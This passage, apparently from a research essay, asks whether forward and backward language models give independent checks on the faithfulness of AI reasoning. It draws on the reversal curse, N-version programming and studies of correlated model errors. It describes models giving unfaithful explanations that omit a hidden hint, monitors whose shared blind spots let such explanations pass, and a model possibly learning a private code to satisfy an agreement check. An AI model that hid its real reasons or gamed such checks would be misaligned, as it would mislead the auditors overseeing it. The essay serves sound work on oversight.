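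One could give these transcripts to two backward models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the tested model's own transcripts. If the reply to the hiring example is right, only the second should recover many of the hints. Either one would also have to do better than a language model that reads the reasoning in the normal direction. When Angdembay and colleagues compared measures with human labels, GPT-4o-mini, reading in the normal direction, scored 0.782, higher than any other measure. It did worse when the answer was wrong (0.679, against 0.830 for correct answers), and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers.

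## Whether two directions from one model are independent checks

A reverse check is useful only if unfaithful explanations fail it more often than faithful ones do. The relevant measure of independence is therefore how often the reverse check still passes when the stated reasons are unfaithful.

Suppose that 30% of a model's explanations are unfaithful and that 90% of the faithful ones pass. Out of 1,000 explanations, 700 are faithful and 630 of those pass. The value of a pass then depends on the other 300:

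| Unfaithful explanations that pass | Number | Chance that a passing explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 60/690, or 9% |
| 80% | 240 | 240/870, or 28% |
| 90% | 270 | 270/900, or 30% |

If 20% of the unfaithful explanations pass, a pass lowers the chance that an explanation is unfaithful from 30% to 9%. If 80% of them pass, the chance falls only to 28%.

A backward model can often disagree with the forward one without being independent of it. Suppose a poor backward model passes 45% of 700 faithful explanations and 40% of 300 unfaithful ones. It rejects more than half of the explanations, yet 120 of the 435 that pass are unfaithful, which is again 28%.

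An auditor may already have one check, such as a language model that reads the reasons in the normal direction, and want to know how much a reverse check would add. Suppose each check misses 20% of the unfaithful explanations. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In general, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16r

where r is the correlation between their errors, and 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that happens 20% of the time.

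| r | Both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The calculation of r should include only unfaithful explanations. Two checks with few false alarms will often agree on faithful ones simply because both are right.

Two checks can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the unfaithful explanations are easy to catch and half are hard. Each check misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, and within each group their errors are independent. Each check still misses 20% overall, but 6.25% of the unfaithful explanations get past both checks, instead of the 4% expected if the errors were independent overall. The correlation r between their errors is therefore about 0.14.

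### Where the dependence comes from

Two directions can also depend on each other because they share parameters, training data or text, or because training has rewarded them for agreeing. A developer can remove some of these causes much more easily than others.

When both directions share parameters, a factual error that affects the forward direction may also affect the backward one. For example, the model that counted five days in a week did so both when answering the question and when reconstructing it. Only using a second model removes this shared source of error.

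However, a second model may have learned the same things from the same training data. This is a particular problem when the stated reason is unfaithful. People who choose a job candidate to please a manager rarely write that down, so any model trained on their texts will treat the candidate's experience as a normal reason for the choice.

The third cause is that the backward model can still read text from the forward direction. If an auditor asks for the missing question in the same conversation, the model can copy the original. Starting a new conversation prevents this, but the backward model still has to read the stated reasons, which may repeat parts of the question.

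The fourth cause is training the two directions to agree, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose an agreement term raises the earlier check's pass rate from 90% to 98% for faithful explanations and from 20% to 80% for unfaithful ones. The chance that a passing explanation is unfaithful then rises from 9% to 26%. A failure is still a good warning, since 81% of the explanations that fail are unfaithful, compared with 77% before. But the check now catches only 60 of the 300 unfaithful explanations, down from 240.

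Before such training, nothing rewarded the two directions for matching, so a match may mean that the reasons really do connect the question and the answer. After it, agreement might have increased because the reasons became more faithful, as the developer wanted, or because the model learned to produce matches in some other way, perhaps through a private code. The auditor can't tell which happened from the rate of agreement alone, so they need a test that wasn't used in training.

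### The reversal curse

Some evidence suggests that the two directions of one model are partly independent. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model that learns "A is B" often cannot recall A when the prompt mentions only B.

They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and trained GPT-3 on short statements about them. Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, and each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest model answered correctly:

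| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the team reversed the name-first facts, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Trying other model sizes, adding more data and including extra facts stated in both orders did not help.

Another of their experiments is closer to a reverse check because it used questions and answers. Llama-1 models learned instructions about how to answer certain questions. They later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions had put the question before the answer, but less than 7% when the answer had come first.

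Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the team 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it could name the child 33% of the time, even though the team counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama-1 models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

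The reversal curse can help a reverse check expose errors, but it also makes the check reject true claims. Suppose a model has learned a false claim about someone's mother from a page that names the child first. It probably won't repeat the error when it works backward from the mother's name, so the mismatch will expose it. But a true claim from the same page would fail in the same way. In the GPT-4 test, two thirds of the correct pairs would have failed a reverse check. The test included no incorrect pairs, so it measures how often the check raises false alarms but not how often it misses errors.

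The curse also applies only to facts that a model has to recall from its parameters. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model can work out that B is A if "A is B" is in the prompt. A backward model always has the stated reasons in its prompt, so the curse doesn't help expose an error that they spell out. For example, the backward model can reuse "a week has five days" if the working includes it. If the working is only "3 × 5 = 15", the backward model has to supply the length of a week itself, and its answer might differ from the forward model's.

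Later work has found several ways to reduce the curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also reduced the curse by training one model on each text in both orders while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to break the curse in ordinary forward models just by adding a form of regularisation to the training data.

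If a developer fixes the curse, the two directions might come to share one memory of each fact, which would make them less independent. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign of this with two training methods that hide parts of a statement and make the model predict them. One method used a model that can read text on both sides of a gap, and the other used an ordinary forward model that reads the statement with gaps before writing the complete version. The table gives accuracy on reversed facts. "A never hidden" means the model never had to predict A from B.

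| Facts | Reads both sides | Forward model | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models learned the backward direction only if they had practised predicting A. In the models' internal states, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In the forward model, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models store each fact twice, once for each direction. Their tests could have missed a more complicated link between the two copies.

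If one model stored the two directions separately, it could have different errors in each, for instance because it had learned one direction poorly. But both are learned from the same sentences, so if a sentence is false, the model will store the falsehood in both directions.

Removing the reversal curse too thoroughly could cause a different problem. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, nurses may wear badges, but not everyone with a badge is a nurse. A backward model that reverses statements too freely might therefore accept a model's explanation that someone is a nurse because she wears a badge.

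### A second opinion or a weaker model

Separate forward and backward models differ too, even when they have the same design and data. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained such pairs from scratch on web text. The only difference was that one model predicted the next token and the other the previous one. Two exact models would have had the same average loss, but the backward models did slightly worse:

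| Language | Forward loss | Backward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | +0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | +2.65% |

This means the backward model typically gave the correct token a probability about 2% lower in English and 7% lower in French.

The gap was small but consistent. With enough training, large enough models showed it in all eight languages in the main tests, and it was usually wider for larger models and for models that could read more text at once. In English, the smallest backward model, with 5 million parameters, did a little better than its forward counterpart. To check whether the gap came from how the text was split into tokens, the team reversed the characters in the Greek and French texts, built new tokens from the reversed text and found the same gap.

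Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some calculations are much easier in one direction than in the other. To illustrate this, they trained models on texts that give two prime numbers below 100,000, followed by their product. Multiplying the primes is much easier than finding them from the product. The minimum loss is 17.64 nats in both directions (a nat is a unit of uncertainty equal to about 1.44 bits). The forward model reached 22.2 nats, while the backward model was still at about 30. The product gave the backward model less than one bit of information about the larger prime.

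If this backward model failed to recover the primes, that would be no evidence that the forward model had multiplied them incorrectly or that its stated reasons were false. So some disagreement between the directions reflects only the backward model's weakness.

A weaker model can still be a useful check if it fails mainly on bad explanations, but its loss is a poor measure of whether it does. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) compared forward and backward versions of GPT-2 trained on twenty years of neuroscience text. The backward models were worse at predicting text at all three sizes, but they did about as well as the forward ones on BrainBench, a test about neuroscience research. Similar scores could come from similar mistakes or different ones, so this result doesn't show that the backward models were independent.

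The bidirectional process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution in forward and reverse order, gives better evidence. Its two readings share parameters, but combining them worked better than combining two forward readings, so the reverse reading apparently corrected some mistakes that a second forward reading would have repeated. Both readings may still miss an unfaithful explanation whose steps are all correct.

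### Two readings of the same text

Work on co-training, a method that trains two classifiers on each other's labels, helps explain when a second reading adds information. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) uses the method to sort web pages by type without labelling many of them by hand. Each page has two kinds of evidence, called views: the words on the page and the words in links to it. A separate classifier learns from each view, starting with a few labelled pages. Each then labels new pages for the other to learn from.

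They prove that this can turn a slightly useful classifier into a very accurate one, provided that the views are independent once the label is known:

P(x₁ | x₂) = P(x₁ | label)

In other words, if someone already knows that a page belongs to a university course, knowing the link words doesn't help them predict the words on the page. The arithmetic above uses the same kind of conditional independence, with "unfaithful" as the label. At the other extreme, if the two views are always identical, the unlabelled pages may add nothing.

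Forward and backward readings of one transcript are close to that extreme because both start from the same text. If the text leaves out the manager's note, neither reader can find it. Reading in a different order may help a reader that makes mistakes, as it did with the process reward model, but it can't supply missing information. The model's activations would provide a different view, as would rerunning the model without the note.

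Co-training theory also shows why training for agreement alone isn't enough. Even when the views are conditionally independent, Blum and Mitchell find four pairs of classifiers that agree perfectly. One pair is right about everything, one is wrong about everything, and the other two give every example the same label. Two faithfulness checks trained only to agree could therefore call every explanation faithful. A developer needs some cases with known labels to rule this out.

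### Shared mistakes in software

Software engineers hoped for similar independence in N-version programming, and one experiment tested whether they got it. In this method, several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold"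 version, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the failures were independent, the chance of this happening in a million tests would be less than one in a billion, according to a rough calculation from the reported failure rates. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the assumption of independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level."

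These programs shared no code, so the students must have made related mistakes or had trouble with the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had expected this, because people tend to go wrong on the same difficult parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covers one program written by students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, agree that engineers can't take independence for granted. They argue that no experiment could establish it at the extremely high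 reliability life-critical software needs.

Whether the two directions are independent has become a practical question again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing many versions of a program, and that people are now experimenting with the approach because language models have made it cheap. Reverse checks are attractive for the same reason.

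Some systems that Knight and Leveson describe use two programs more cautiously, treating disagreement as a warning. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a set amount. A railway system in Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Other engineers had proposed testing software by assuming its output was correct whenever two versions agreed, which would miss every fault the versions shared. Treating agreement between two directions as proof that an explanation is faithful has the same weakness.

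### Shared mistakes between language models

Recent measurements show that different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

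| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two people with nothing in common might choose the same one. The figures also leave out how often two models both get a question wrong, so they can't be used as values of r.

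Choosing a model from another company reduced the agreement only modestly. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after adjusting for other factors, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 points more often, and two models of average accuracy from different companies would still agree on their errors about 60% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

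More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated, which suggests that one model may not reliably catch another's mistakes in hiring.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for accuracy. An older measure, which they build on, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

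(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their chance agreement is 82%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% of the questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When two checks make the same number of errors, this score equals the correlation r from the start of this section. The new measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

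The team had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but the link remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

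In a comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. If this trend has continued, using stronger models for both directions could make each direction more accurate but their remaining errors more alike.

Both studies measured errors on questions with known answers, not how often two models overlook the same unfaithful reasons. That overlap could be larger than the overlap in errors, because unfaithful reasons often look convincing to any reader, or smaller, if one model is familiar with the other's habits.

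### Four ways to arrange the two directions

An auditor can choose how much the forward and backward models have in common:

| Arrangement | Shared parameters | Shared training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model prompted twice | Yes | Yes | RCoT, FOBAR |
| One model trained in both directions | Yes | Yes | Meet in the Middle |
| Separate models trained on the same data | No | Yes | LEDOM and its matched forward model |
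| Models from different families | No | Partly | A backward model from another company |

Prompting one model twice is the least expensive option, but the errors in the two directions are probably the most correlated. Starting a new conversation removes the forward text, but any false information the model learned in training remains. The reverse pass may still catch careless mistakes, as RCoT did with many misreadings, because the model might not repeat them.

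A model trained in both directions has been trained on the backward task directly, and may store some facts separately for each direction. But its training may also reward the two directions for agreeing, as in Meet in the Middle, which would make them less independent. If the backward direction also has to recover the model's own activations, each change that improves it can alter those activations. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by keeping the target model fixed and training separate copies of it.

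Separate models trained on the same data can't share an error that arose by chance during one model's training. They can still share any falsehood in the data. Knight and Leveson's students were in a similar position, because the rules let them consult the same reference books. (Reverse Reward itself used LEDOM with other developers' mathematics models, so it is closer to the next arrangement.)

Models from different families share the least, but much of their training data may still come from the same public sources. The results from Kim and Goel show that their errors are far from independent. *Deliberative Credit Assignment*, an untested proposal for training models to reason faithfully, argues that a model shouldn't review its own reasoning because the biases that made the reasoning unfaithful would also affect the review. It suggests using several models from different companies and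 training only on judgments they agree on. Using separate reviewers seems sensible, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The most independent backward model isn't necessarily the most useful. To recover the note in the hiring example, a backward model has to learn from the hiring model's transcripts, so it shares some data with the model under test. A reasonable compromise would be to train a backward model from another family on full transcripts from the tested model, without rewarding it for agreeing with that model. An auditor would then have to measure whether the gain in knowledge was worth the loss of independence.

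### Measuring the dependence with planted errors

To measure r, a researcher needs explanations already known to be unfaithful, such as transcripts in which a planted hint changed the answer but the stated reasons omit the hint. The researcher then runs both checks on the same transcripts.

Suppose there are 1,000 such transcripts, with these invented results:

| | Backward check misses | Backward check catches |
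|---|---|---|
| Forward check misses | 120 | 80 |
| Forward check catches | 80 | 720 |

Each check misses 200, so if their errors were independent, both would miss about 40 of the same transcripts. They actually both miss 120, or 12%, and solving 0.04 + 0.16r = 0.12 gives r = 0.5. The margin of error on r would be about ±0.07 with 1,000 transcripts, but about ±0.2 with only 100, too wide to distinguish many of the arrangements from one another.

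The test also needs faithful transcripts to measure false alarms, because otherwise a backward model that rejects everything would get a perfect score. Repeating the test on the same transcripts with each of the four arrangements would show how much independence a separate model or a different model family adds.

Known causes serve the same purpose here as the gold program did for Knight and Leveson. Without it, they would have had to treat two versions as correct whenever they agreed, and would have missed many shared failures. A faithfulness test that gets its labels from another language model has this problem, because that model may overlook the same explanations as the checks do.

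Planted errors also have to resemble the ones a model makes by itself. If a researcher changes "seven days in a week" to "five" in a finished explanation, a backward model that has learned the right number may catch it easily. The dangerous errors are the ones both directions share, so a test made up of errors the model wouldn't make by itself will make the two directions look more independent than they are.

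A researcher could use the design of the reversal-curse experiments to plant errors in what the model learns. The researcher would train the model on invented facts, some with the name first and some in both orders, and then ask it questions that depend on them. Half of the facts would contradict a reference list. If the reverse check caught more of the false facts learned in only one order than of those learned in both, that would look like evidence of independence. But the researcher would also have to count how many of the true facts failed the check. If they failed just as often as the false ones, the check would only be detecting which facts the model couldn't recall in reverse.
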